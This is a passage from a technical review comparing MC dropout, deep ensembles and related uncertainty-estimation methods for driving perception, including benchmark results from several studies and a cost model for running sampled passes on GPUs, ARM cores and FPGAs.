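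In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2020) compared the methods on two tasks closer to driving: street-scene segmentation and depth completion, which fills in a full distance map from a camera image and scattered lidar points. They trained the networks on synthetic images and tested them on real ones. With the same number of passes, ensembles gave more reliable uncertainty estimates than MC dropout.

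The best result for a dropout ensemble came from medicine. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, with the least certain cases referred to a doctor. An ensemble of dropout networks did best on the remaining cases. Some methods that had led on small standard benchmarks did worse here than simpler ones, which is a reason to be cautious about rankings from such benchmarks.

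### Five methods on the same networks

Njieutcheu Tassi tested a single network, MC dropout, a deep ensemble and a dropout ensemble on the same architectures, so his thesis allows a direct comparison of the dropout ensemble with the two methods it combines. He used 32 by 32 pixel images from four datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB). Each network had a small version and a large one with roughly four times as many weights.

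The ensembles had 20 members. MC dropout used 100 samples at a dropout rate of 0.5. Its masks applied only to the features entering the final layers, and also multiplied the surviving features by random Gaussian factors. The dropout ensemble drew 100 samples from each of its 20 members, giving 2,000 predictions per image.

The fifth method, feature averaging, is his own proposal. It splits each member $m$ into layers $h_m$ that extract features and final layers $g_m$ that classify them. Each member then classifies the average of its own features and those of every member in turn, including itself:

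$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M} g_m\!\left(\frac{h_m(x)+h_n(x)}{2}\right)$$

The other member's features disturb the input to $g_m$ much as a dropout mask would, but this requires no dropout rate and gives the same result every time. An ensemble of 20 members produces 400 predictions this way.

To measure how well the methods separate correct from incorrect predictions, he compared their mean confidence on 1,000 correctly classified test images and on three artificial sets of inputs. One set contained photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes. The other two contained correctly classified images with either their quarters swapped diagonally or very strong noise added. He counted every prediction on all three sets as wrong.

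These results are for the large networks on CIFAR-10. All values are percentages except the time, which is the mean inference time over 100 test images.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Confidence when right | On other classes | On swapped quarters | On strong noise | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 86.0 | 86.4 | 2.1 | 95.9 | 88.3 | 57.9 | 64.4 | 0.06 |
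| MC dropout | 85.8 | 70.6 | 15.2 | 82.7 | 35.7 | 38.6 | 39.2 | 1.33 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.2 | 83.5 | 6.8 | 96.4 | 38.4 | 50.3 | 52.0 | 1.22 |
| Dropout ensemble | 89.7 | 69.9 | 19.8 | 83.5 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 28.0 | 22.30 |
| Feature averaging | 89.8 | 69.3 | 20.5 | 83.2 | 19.4 | 36.2 | 30.1 | 5.00 |

And these are the results for the large networks on traffic signs, the dataset closest to driving:

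| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence when right | On other classes | On swapped quarters | On strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 93.4 | 3.9 | 99.7 | 56.9 | 53.6 | 94.4 |
| MC dropout | 93.4 | 3.5 | 94.1 | 26.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.7 | 2.6 | 99.1 | 34.1 | 39.2 | 32.7 |
| Dropout ensemble | 94.7 | 9.1 | 92.2 | 17.9 | 27.6 | 21.9 |
| Feature averaging | 94.6 | 17.2 | 84.3 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.0 |

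The ensemble was more accurate than the single network in every experiment, while MC dropout at best roughly matched the single network. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, MC dropout reduced accuracy from 83.1% to 78.0%. Njieutcheu Tassi attributes this drop to the dropout rate of 0.5, which does not suit every network and dataset.

The single network had the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10, but it was also the most confident of the methods on photographs of classes it had never seen, with a mean confidence of 88%. A developer who chose a method by calibration on ordinary test images would have picked the single network.

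Njieutcheu Tassi concludes that dropout ensembles and feature averaging separate correct from incorrect predictions better than the other methods, because they have lower confidence on the artificial errors. But their confidence on correct answers is also lower, so the gap between confidence on correct answers and confidence on errors is more informative. On CIFAR-10, this gap is 44 points for the plain ensemble and 56 for the dropout ensemble on noisy images, but 58 and 59 on unfamiliar classes. His tables allow 24 comparisons of the two ensembles, across four datasets, two network sizes and three kinds of artificial error. The dropout ensemble has the wider gap in 18, the plain ensemble in 5, and one is a tie. The dropout ensemble's advantage is often small, and on CIFAR-10 with small networks the plain ensemble has the wider gap in all three comparisons.

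In the same calculation, the ensemble has a wider gap than MC dropout in 16 of the 24 comparisons, which is a clearer ranking than he gives. The result does change with the dataset, the network and the type of error, and he argues that for this reason nobody can claim that ensembles capture uncertainty better.

A gap between averages is a rough measure, because two groups of scores can have very different means and still overlap a lot. The separation test also leaves out untampered images that the networks misclassified, so we can learn little from it about the ordinary mistakes a vehicle makes on a familiar road, such as taking a partly hidden cyclist for a pedestrian.

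### Why averaged predictions are underconfident

The high calibration errors in the tables come mostly from confidence that is too low. Part of the reason is arithmetic. The confidence of an averaged prediction is its largest class probability, and this can never exceed the average confidence of the individual predictions:

$$\max_c \bar p_c \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_c p_{k,c}$$

The confidence of the averaged prediction equals the members' average confidence only if all members share a top class. Any disagreement about the top class makes it lower. Averaging separately trained networks also tends to raise accuracy, so confidence and accuracy move in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10, the large single network had a mean confidence of 86.4% and an accuracy of 86.0%, close to the ideal of equal values, while the ensemble had a mean confidence of 83.5% and an accuracy of 90.2%.

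If the members are overconfident, the same effect can improve calibration. The small network on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 89.8% but an accuracy of 83.1%. Its ensemble had a confidence of 84.6% and an accuracy of 89.5%, and the calibration error fell from 7.0 to 5.2. Whether an ensemble is better calibrated than a single network therefore depends partly on how overconfident its members are.

Dropout lowers confidence further because each pass drops about half the features. In the dropout ensemble with large networks on CIFAR-10, mean confidence was 19.8 points below accuracy. The calibration error was also 19.8, and the two can be equal only if no bin is overconfident.

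Njieutcheu Tassi tried to correct this by averaging the logits and then applying softmax once. If three members give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average probability is 0.70, but averaging the logits gives 0.77 because logits stretch differences near 0 and 1. Across his experiments, accuracy changed by only about 0.1 points, while calibration improved. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's ECE fell from 6.8 to 2.7 and the dropout ensemble's from 19.8 to 10.4. On traffic signs, the dropout ensemble's ECE fell from 9.1 to 1.5.

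The drawback of averaging logits is that one extreme logit can outweigh all the others. If one member gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9999 and three others give it 0.3, the average probability is 0.475, so the ensemble narrowly decides against a pedestrian. Averaging logits gives 0.84. Strong noise can produce such extreme logits. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, averaging logits instead of probabilities raised the ensemble's mean confidence from around 50% to 85%.

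He also tried weaker regularisation (the measures that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). He cut the dropout rate before the final layers from 0.5 to 0.01 and stopped rotating, shifting and adding noise to the training images. Calibration improved for all the averaging methods. On Fashion-MNIST, MC dropout's ECE fell from 17.5 to 1.5 and its accuracy rose from 89.1% to 92.2%. On traffic signs, the basic ensemble had a lower ECE than basic MC dropout with strong regularisation (2.6 against 3.5), but a slightly higher one with weak regularisation (1.5 against 1.4).

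On CIFAR-10, weak regularisation raised the ensemble's mean confidence on photographs of unfamiliar classes from 38% to 99%. This figure is extreme enough to need replication, but it means that 20 separately trained networks nearly all agreed on wrong answers. The dropout ensemble's predictions varied more on those photographs.

Njieutcheu Tassi concludes from these results that good calibration and good separation conflict. For safety-critical uses, he recommends averaging probabilities, training with strong regularisation and accepting the higher calibration error. That seems too pessimistic, because a developer can often correct low confidences after training without changing how the outputs rank by confidence, so that only the rejection threshold has to change. The conflict he found applies to changes in averaging or training, which can alter that ranking. He leaves testing whether existing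 calibration methods keep confidence low on wrong predictions to future work.

### Dropping whole blocks of a detector

His networks are small by current standards and only classify images. Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved to object detectors, where randomness can take other forms than dropping single units. Many modern detectors consist largely of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $F_l(x_l)$ to its input $x_l$. Stochastic depth is a training technique that skips some of these corrections at random. Monte Carlo stochastic depth keeps the skipping on in operation and, like MC dropout, compares several passes:

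$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \frac{b_l}{q_l}\,F_l(x_l)$$

Here $b_l$ is 1 with probability $q_l$ and 0 otherwise. When $b_l$ is 0, the input goes through unchanged. Dividing by $q_l$ keeps the expected output the same.

Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, compared stochastic depth with MC dropout and with MC DropBlock, which switches off contiguous patches of a feature map. They used three detectors, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. They then trained the detectors further with the random layers switched on. When this extra training was brief, the detectors became fragile and tolerated drop rates of only about 1%.

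The table shows the setting that Müller and colleagues judged the best compromise for each method. Mean average precision (mAP) measures detection quality on a scale from 0 to 1. AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, averages the precision of the detections that remain as the system rejects more of them, starting with the least certain. Higher values are better for both metrics.

| Detector | Method | Drop rate | Confidence threshold | mAP | ECE | AUARC |
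|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | MC dropout | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| | MC DropBlock | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.258 | 0.200 | 0.653 |
| | MC stochastic depth | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | MC dropout | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| | MC DropBlock | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.473 | 0.063 | 0.771 |
| | MC stochastic depth | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
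| RT-DETRx | MC dropout | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
| | MC DropBlock | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.420 | 0.077 | 0.813 |
| | MC stochastic depth | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

MC dropout detected objects best on all three detectors, but stochastic depth ranked its errors better than dropout on all three. Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and the quality of uncertainty. However, most of the configurations compared differ in more than the method. In their experiments, the confidence threshold, below which detections are discarded before evaluation, had the largest influence on the balance between mAP and AUARC. Stochastic depth had a higher threshold than dropout on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8x, and a higher threshold tends to raise AUARC.

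RT-DETRx is the only detector on which dropout and stochastic depth use the same layers, drop rate, number of samples and threshold. Stochastic depth still has the better AUARC and ECE there, but a lower mAP and a worse Brier score. Averages over all workable settings also weaken the case for stochastic depth on Faster R-CNN, where dropout had a slightly higher AUARC at every placement tested.

The position of the random layers mattered at least as much as their type. With dropout in a single layer of YOLOv8x, the average AUARC was 0.725 for the first layer and 0.824 for the last. Using stochastic depth instead of dropout in the last layer raised it only to 0.826. On RT-DETRx, later layers gave better calibration and ranking, but on YOLOv8x, later layers gave better ranking and early layers better calibration. These results support placing random layers near the output to find errors, but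 they don't establish a rule for every detector or measure.

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles behaved almost identically on unfamiliar styles of image. When the test images changed from ordinary photographs to pictures of tattoos, the mAP of YOLOv8x with dropout fell from 0.499 to 0.156, while its mean entropy rose by only 22%. Faster R-CNN's entropy nearly doubled. Müller and colleagues interpreted the small rise in YOLOv8x as overconfidence, but they calculated entropy differently for the two detectors. For YOLOv8x they averaged a separate yes-or-no entropy over all 80 classes, most of which are irrelevant to any one object, so the two detectors' entropy ranges aren't directly comparable.

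The study can help a developer choose which kind of randomness to add to a single network. Because it did not include a deep ensemble, it cannot show whether an ensemble would give better uncertainty estimates.

### Ensembles against dropout on a modern detector

*Uncertainty Estimation for Single Stage Object Detection*, a master's thesis at Heidelberg University (Mielke, 2025), compares dropout with an ensemble, using a small version of YOLOv8. Mielke trained 20 ensemble members from different random weights. He also trained dropout networks, each with dropout in the backbone (which extracts features), the neck (which combines them) or the head (which outputs boxes and classes), at a rate of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Each dropout network made 20 passes, so both methods had 20 predictions per image. He tested them on COCO images altered with brightness changes, noise, motion blur or pixelation, at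 five levels of severity.

Mielke concludes that ensembles were more robust and gave better estimates of epistemic uncertainty than MC dropout, which needed high dropout rates in the head to be effective. Higher rates also lowered detection quality on clean images during training, so getting a useful spread of predictions meant losing some accuracy. Dropout in the head appeared to help under the strongest brightness change. The network with a rate of 0.5 produced 4.17 detections per image, compared with 3.38 for the reference network without dropout, though these counts don't show how many detections were correct.

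Mielke's main test was whether uncertainty rises as images get worse. The ensemble's uncertainty usually did, by about 7% to 10% under the brightness changes and by around 45% for classification under noise. However, uncertainty about box positions rose up to the third noise level and then fell. By the fifth level, the reference network detected only 0.08 objects per image, down from 4.88, and the average size of the remaining boxes had nearly doubled. Mielke attributes the fall to survivorship bias, since the detector found only large, easy objects and uncertainty can't be measured for objects it missed. Average uncertainty over detected objects can therefore fall while the detector misses almost everything.

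The rule for merging predictions may add to this bias. In the final tests, an object counted only if at least half of the predictions included it. This removes objects that only a few members detected, and with them some of the disagreement about whether an object is there, which is the most important kind for a vehicle.

### A result in dropout's favour

The clearest recent case of MC dropout outperforming an ensemble comes from outside perception. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained networks to stand in for slow simulations of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. The networks use the thicknesses of two steel parts to predict how each point on the beam moves over 101 time steps. Chavare used 85 simulations for training and 5 for testing.

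One network learned its dropout rates through Concrete Dropout and made 50 passes. All 25 dropout layers started at a rate of 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143. The highest rates were mostly in the layers that feed the beam's geometry into the prediction. The ensemble had ten members with the same architecture and number of training epochs, but without dropout.

Chavare measured coverage, the share of time steps at which the simulated position of one point on the beam's front face lies within two standard deviations of the mean prediction. A well-calibrated normal distribution would cover about 95%. The dropout network covered 100% in all five tests, with bands averaging 12.6 to 15.3 millimetres wide for a point that moves about 180 millimetres. The study reports a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, with better coverage for dropout, and disputes the view that ensembles are the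 default gold standard for such models.

Five tests are very few. Each has 101 time steps, but neighbouring steps are closely related, so they do not count as 505 independent trials. A method that fully covered only 55% of all possible crashes would still cover all five about one time in twenty. Three of the five test beams have a thickness outside the study's stated range of 1.4 to 2.6 millimetres, so it isn't clear how similar the tests were to the training data. The least accurate prediction had the widest band, but the rank correlation between band width and error over all five tests is only 0.2.

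The coverage figures carry over poorly to perception because the simulation has two varying inputs, no sensor noise and no unfamiliar objects, and its output is a smooth curve. Learning the dropout rates carries over better because it removes a manual choice that distorts many comparisons.

### Why the rankings disagree

An ensemble needs no dropout rate, so when a study uses one fixed rate for every network, its results for MC dropout depend as much on that rate as on the method. Njieutcheu Tassi used 0.5 for every network, while the rates that Chavare's network learned stayed close to 0.1. Tuning can also favor MC dropout. Müller and colleagues chose the best settings on the same COCO images they report results on, which makes those results look somewhat better than they would on new images.

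The effect of MC dropout on accuracy also depends on network size. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the small network's accuracy by 5.1 points but the large network's by only 0.3, probably because a large network has more spare features.

Which method is best can depend on the measure. Among the large networks on CIFAR-10, the single network had the lowest calibration error, the deep ensemble had the highest accuracy, and feature averaging had the lowest confidence on unfamiliar classes. For a vehicle that hands over control or brakes when it is unsure, a better guide than any of these would be the error that remains after rejecting uncertain predictions, measured on realistic road images.

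### What a comparison at equal cost would need

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles can be matched on running time, memory or training. Giving both methods 20 passes makes running time roughly equal, but not memory or training. To match memory, a researcher could compare one large dropout network with an ensemble of several small networks. Four of Njieutcheu Tassi's small CIFAR-10 networks have 20.1 million weights in total, close to the 21.4 million in one large network, but he tested only ensembles of 20. To match training, a researcher could give dropout as many training runs as the ensemble and use the extra runs to find a good dropout rate and placement.

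Both methods would also need to have their confidences corrected in the same way on held-out images and, for detectors, to use the same confidence threshold and rule for merging boxes. Each experiment should be repeated with new random initial weights, because a difference of one or two points could be luck. The test set should contain ordinary mistakes as well as artificial ones. Ensemble variants that use less memory or computation would have to meet the same conditions.

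No study described here meets all of these conditions, but some compare the methods at equal numbers of passes or similar running times. Gustafsson and colleagues and Mielke both used equal numbers of passes, and both favoured ensembles. Njieutcheu Tassi's tables include two comparisons at similar running times, apparently by accident. With large networks on CIFAR-10, 20 ensemble members took 1.22 seconds and 100 dropout samples took 1.33. On Fashion-MNIST the times were 1.21 and 1.14. In both cases the ensemble was about 4 points more accurate, had less than half the calibration error, and had a wider confidence gap for all three kinds of artificial error. If memory and training are no obstacle, the evidence at similar running time favours the ensemble.

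Dropout ensembles have not been compared with plain ensembles at equal running time. On CIFAR-10 with large networks, the dropout ensemble took 18 times as long as the plain one. A plain ensemble with more members might have been a better use of that time, since extra members reduce the sampling error more than extra samples do. But a vehicle computer with room for only five networks can't add members. The useful experiment there would compare five members run once each with the same five run four times each, and measure whether the extra 15 passes help detect more mistakes.

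## What does it cost to run the passes in sequence or in parallel?

A developer can get several predictions per image from MC dropout, an ensemble or both, and can run the passes in sequence or in parallel with any of these methods. Ten dropout passes can run one after another, or as a single batch containing ten copies of the image. The members of an ensemble can run one at a time on a single processor, or side by side.

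Discussions of running time and memory often assume that the method determines whether the passes run in sequence or in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani wrote that dropout passes could run concurrently, which would keep the running time constant. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, object that hardware with limited resources may not allow this, and that MC dropout is then clearly slower than a single prediction. They call ensembles memory-intensive when the members run concurrently, but the members can also run in sequence. Arnez and colleagues rate the computational budget of MC dropout as "fair" and that of deep ensembles as "high", although the same number of passes through networks of the same size takes about the same amount of arithmetic. An ensemble always adds more weights to store and more networks to train.

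### A simple cost model

Let $W$ be the memory for one network's weights, $A$ the peak memory for its activations (the intermediate results a processor has to hold during a pass), and $L$ the time one pass takes on its own. With $M$ members and $S$ samples from each, running every pass in sequence costs

$$\text{time} = M S L \qquad\qquad \text{memory} = M W + A$$

The passes can all use the same activation memory, because the software only needs to keep their outputs. An ensemble without dropout has $S = 1$, and MC dropout on one network has $M = 1$.

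If all the passes run at once on one processor, each needs its own activation memory, but samples from the same member still share its weights:

$$\text{memory} = M W + M S A$$

The time then stays near $L$ only while the processor has idle capacity. Suppose a single pass uses a share $u$ of what the processor can do. A batch of $B$ passes takes roughly

$$T(B) = L \cdot \max(1,\; uB)$$

Once $uB$ reaches 1 the processor is saturated, and each further pass adds as much time as its arithmetic requires.

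The passes can also run on separate processors. This keeps the time near $L$ for any number of passes, but hardware and power grow in proportion to that number. MC dropout also loses its memory advantage if each processor has its own memory, because each processor needs a copy of the weights.

### An example with 50 milliseconds per frame

The following numbers are illustrative. A network has 100 MB of weights and 150 MB of peak activations, one pass takes 10 ms, and the camera delivers a new frame every 50 ms. The last two columns show the time for a fully parallel run if one pass uses 25% or 80% of the processor.

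| Arrangement | Time in sequence | Memory in sequence | Memory in parallel | Parallel time, 25% | Parallel time, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10 ms | 250 MB | 250 MB | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Ten dropout samples | 100 ms | 250 MB | 1.6 GB | 25 ms | 80 ms |
| Five members | 50 ms | 650 MB | 1.25 GB | 12.5 ms | 40 ms |
| Five members, ten samples each | 500 ms | 650 MB | 8 GB | 125 ms | 400 ms |

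When the passes run in sequence, the five-member ensemble finishes just as the next frame arrives, which leaves no time to merge boxes or plan a response. The ten dropout samples take twice the available time. The dropout ensemble takes half a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres. Running the dropout ensemble in parallel needs 8 GB of memory and still misses the deadline, even if a single pass uses only a quarter of the processor.

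Most of that 8 GB would be wasted. A developer can split each member's samples into smaller batches of $B$ and run the batches in turn, which costs

$$\text{time} = M \left\lceil \frac{S}{B} \right\rceil T(B) \qquad\qquad \text{memory} = M W + B A$$

The brackets mean rounding up. At 25% use, the dropout ensemble needs ten batches of five, each taking 12.5 ms. The total is 125 ms, the same as for the fully parallel run, but the memory is only 1.25 GB. With the same batch size, ten samples from one network finish in 25 ms and use 850 MB instead of 1.6 GB. It therefore makes sense to use the smallest batch that saturates the processor, because a larger one takes more memory without saving time.

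An ensemble can also use less memory than the table shows, $W + A$ or 250 MB, by holding only one member at a time, but the software then has to reload every member for each frame. If storage delivers 5 GB per second, each load takes 20 ms, and five members take 150 ms instead of 50. Loading the next member while the current one runs shortens this to 110 ms but requires space for two sets of weights. Neither version meets the deadline. MC dropout needs no reloading because its one set of weights stays in memory.

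### What the software does by default

Common libraries let the developer choose between sequential and parallel passes with one setting. In TorchUncertainty's *mc_dropout*, a wrapper that adds MC dropout to an existing network, the setting `on_batch` runs the passes in parallel by enlarging the batch instead of looping over them. It is on by default, and the documentation warns that it can cause "weird errors" when memory runs short. The Python library Baal has a similar setting, `replicate_in_memory`, also on by default. Baal's *FAQ* advises turning it off if the passes do not fit in memory, so that they run in a loop.

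With these defaults, raising the number of samples from 10 to 50 also raises peak memory, which a developer may not notice on a large workstation but will notice on a vehicle computer. According to the documentation of alr, another library with a batched option, memory use is multiplied by the number of passes. Under the cost model, this is an upper limit because the weights are not duplicated. In the example, a batch of ten passes needs 6.4 times the memory of one pass.

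### How soon a processor saturates

In his doctoral thesis at Heidelberg University, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) timed small networks on ARM processor cores, which are common in embedded devices. His batches contain different images, but copies of one image would take about the same amount of computation.

The table shows times in milliseconds for two versions of LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits. The ten-head version is an ensemble whose members share all layers except the last. The mean–variance version makes a single pass, carrying a mean and a variance through every layer.

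| Images in batch | Ten heads, Cortex-A72 | Ten heads, Cortex-A76 | Mean–variance, Cortex-A72 | Mean–variance, Cortex-A76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.23 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 7.77 | 3.03 |
| 16 | 1.32 | 0.46 | 15.58 | 6.33 |
| 32 | 2.71 | 0.63 | 32.91 | 13.60 |
| 64 | 4.89 | 1.11 | 70.82 | 27.46 |
| 128 | 8.00 | 2.93 | 150.72 | 61.92 |

With ten heads, a batch of 16 images took 1.7 times as long as a single image on the faster A76 core and 2.6 times as long on the A72. Batching therefore saved a lot of time, but the time rose gradually from the start, so the formula for $T(B)$ underestimates the time for small batches. It also doesn't account for the slowdown at large batches on the A76, where doubling the batch from 64 to 128 images made processing take 2.6 times as long, possibly because the data no longer fitted in the processor's cache, its small store of fast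 memory.

The mean–variance network gained almost nothing from batching. On both cores, 128 images took more than 120 times as long as one. Klein attributes this to the network frequently reading and writing the mean–variance pairs, and to steps that have to wait for one another. A processor can have many arithmetic units free and still run slowly because it is waiting for data from memory.

Memory bandwidth also affects dropout and ensembles differently. Suppose memory delivers 50 GB per second, so reading the example network's 100 MB of weights takes 2 ms. If the weights don't fit in the cache, ten dropout passes in sequence read them ten times, which takes 20 ms. A batch can read each layer's weights once and apply them to all ten copies of the input, so the reading takes 2 ms. Reading the weights of five ensemble members takes 10 ms whether they run in sequence or in parallel, because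 each member has its own weights. For the same number of passes, batching should therefore save more time for dropout than for an ensemble. The saving may be small for networks that process large images, because activations often make up most of their memory traffic and each pass has its own activations.

Saturation also depends on the software. Klein timed ordinary networks on batches of 10 and 100 images, before and after a compiler tuned the code for each processor. Without tuning, the larger batch took between 9.8 and 10.2 times as long on all three cores he tested, so it saved essentially no time per image. With tuning, a simple three-layer network on the A76 took only 3.2 times as long. LeNet-5 still took 9 times as long, which suggests that ten images already nearly saturated the core.

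All of these networks are tiny. A high-definition camera frame has about 2,600 times as many pixels as a 28-by-28 digit image. A graphics processor (GPU) has far more arithmetic units than an ARM core, but a full camera frame also gives it much more to do at once. A single pass may therefore use most of the GPU, and if it does, the 80% column of the example is a better guide than the 25% column. A developer can check this by timing batches of one, two and four on the target hardware.

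### Timings of passes run in sequence

When passes run in a loop, the time grows roughly in proportion to their number, as predicted. Baal's tutorial *Speeding up Monte-Carlo Inference With MCCachingModule* gives times for MC dropout on VGG16, a large image classifier from 2014. Running the CIFAR-10 test set through the network on a consumer graphics card took 2 minutes 58 seconds with 20 passes, 7 minutes 27 seconds with 50, and 13 minutes 45 seconds with 100. Five times as many passes took 4.6 times as long. The test set has 10,000 images, so each pass took about 0.9 ms per image. Because the images ran in batches of 32, a vehicle that must process each frame as it arrives would probably wait longer for each pass.

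In Njieutcheu Tassi's CIFAR-10 timings, a 20-member ensemble took about 20 times as long as one large network, as expected if the members ran in sequence. However, 100 dropout samples took only about 22 times as long as one pass. The masks applied only near the output, so the software may have run the earlier layers once and reused their result. Alternatively, it may have run the samples as a batch.

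Klein also gives eight times for a ten-member ensemble, but each equals ten times the single-network time to within rounding. He may have calculated them instead of measuring them, so they aren't a test of the model. His table, which gives times for a batch of 128 digit images, is more useful for showing the effect of the compiler.

| LeNet-5 | Cortex-A72, untuned | Cortex-A72, tuned | Cortex-A76, untuned | Cortex-A76, tuned |
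|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 59.4 ms | 8.2 ms | 26.5 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Ten-member ensemble | 594.3 ms | 81.7 ms | 265.0 ms | 25.5 ms |

On the A76, tuning cut the run time by a factor of about ten, so a tuned ensemble of ten would be slightly faster than a single untuned network. A team that finds an ensemble too slow should check how well its code uses the processor before removing members.

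Small networks can deviate from the model in the other direction, because starting a pass takes time however little arithmetic it contains. Klein timed a Bayesian network that draws new weights for each of 30 passes, using Pyro, a library for probabilistic models. On the A72, a three-layer version took 735 ms for 10 images and 775 ms for 100, so arithmetic on the images must have been a small part of the total. A tuned ordinary network of the same type took 0.19 ms for 10 images, and 30 passes at that speed would take less than 6 ms. Some of the gap comes from drawing the random weights, but much of it is probably software overhead. Klein reports that his single-pass method is up to 4,200 times as fast as the sampled network, but that speedup comes from both a better method and better-compiled code.

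The same caution applies to an earlier timing of a dropout ensemble. In *Fully Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp (2019) rebuilt the pedestrian-avoidance system of Lütjens and colleagues and ran its 100 passes serially, which took 119.8 ms on average. Their alternative, a network that stores a mean and a variance for each weight, needs one pass and took 29.7 ms.

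The 100 passes took 119.8 ms, four times as long as the single pass through Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp's network. The two networks have different designs, and Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp give no time for a single pass through one ensemble member, so the ratio doesn't show how much of the difference comes from repetition and how much from design. Each member has only 16 units and doesn't process images, so 100 passes require so little arithmetic that software overhead probably accounts for most of the time. Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp note that running the passes in parallel would greatly reduce the time but would still take much more computing resource than their network. Neither the 119.8 ms nor the ratio of four is a useful estimate for a camera network with billions of operations per pass.

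### Building the samples into a chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits a developer can configure for one task. *Enhancing Dropout-based Bayesian Neural Networks with Multi-Exit on FPGA* (Chen, Castelli and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to run MC dropout on such a chip. Temporal mapping builds one circuit and runs the samples through it in sequence. Spatial mapping builds a separate circuit for each sample, so they all run in parallel.

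Chen and colleagues tested spatial mapping on three image classifiers with up to seven or eight samples. Latency stayed almost the same as the number of samples grew, whereas without spatial mapping it rose linearly.

This is the constant running time that Gal and Ghahramani described, but it was easy to achieve in this test because dropout came only after the last convolutional layer. The design runs most of the network once, stores the result and repeats only the end. Copying a whole camera network eight times would take far more circuitry. The researchers also reduced the numerical precision and the number of channels to make the networks fit, and the latencies are estimates from the design software, not timings of a running chip.

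A batch on a GPU gets slower as the processor fills up, while a spatially mapped design on an FPGA keeps its speed until the chip has no room for another circuit. The developer then has to let several samples share a circuit. If a chip has room for four sample circuits, eight samples take two rounds. Chen and colleagues therefore combine spatial mapping with circuit sharing to suit the available time and space.

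Their designs also show the overhead of generating random masks, which the model above leaves out. Adding dropout hardly changed the number of multipliers or memory blocks on the chip, but it used more logic. With eight dropout layers, one network used nearly 13% more flip-flops, which each store one bit. A single dropout layer needed only about 1% to 2% more logic resources. Latency was lower with masks fixed in advance, especially in networks with many dropout layers.

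### Spreading the passes over several processors

When one processor is saturated, a developer can add more. The minimum number is the total work per frame divided by the time between frames. In the earlier example, if one pass uses the whole processor, ten dropout samples take 100 ms of work every 50 ms, so they need at least two processors, and the dropout ensemble needs at least ten.

How the processors share the work determines how old each result is. If ten processors each take five of a frame's 50 passes, the result is ready after 50 ms. If instead each processor handles every tenth frame by itself, the system processes as many frames per second, but each result arrives 500 ms after its frame. Frame rate therefore doesn't distinguish the two designs, although only the first would let a car brake in time.

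Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, tested dividing the samples among GPUs in this way during training, when the network also makes several random passes over the same data. They define efficiency as the time to run some number of samples on one GPU divided by the time to run $p$ times as many on $p$ GPUs, so perfect scaling gives 100%.

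A small image transformer with random weights kept nearly constant efficiency up to 16 GPUs. The one MC dropout network in the study, which forecast electricity demand with two layers of 128 units, lost efficiency sharply beyond four GPUs. A weather model with over 200 million parameters stayed above 90% efficiency up to four GPUs and fell to 80% at eight, where a training step took 25% longer than with perfect scaling. Each GPU could hold only two of the weather model's samples, so using 16 samples required spreading them across GPUs.

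Özdemir and colleagues attribute the dropout network's loss to communication, which took a long time relative to the small amount of computation. Each of their computers held four GPUs, so runs on more than four also had to exchange data between computers, which may have added to the loss. During training, the GPUs combine corrections for every weight after each step. In a vehicle they would exchange only predictions, so communication should take less time. But every processor needs its own copy of the camera frame, and the combined estimate is ready only when the slowest processor has finished, which matters for proving a worst-case time.

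In a vehicle too, each processor needs a different random seed. If two processors start from the same seed, they draw the same masks, and ten passes produce only five different predictions. Each processor also has to report its mean along with its spread, because averaging the spreads alone leaves out the disagreement between ensemble members.

### Power and energy

Running passes in parallel doesn't reduce the arithmetic, so it saves little energy unless it avoids repeated memory reads or idle time. If a processor draws 30 watts for 10 ms per pass, ten passes use about 3 joules whether they run in sequence or in parallel. At 20 frames per second, that averages 60 watts, compared with 6 watts for a single pass per frame. In an electric car that power comes from the battery, and in any vehicle the cooling system has to remove the heat.

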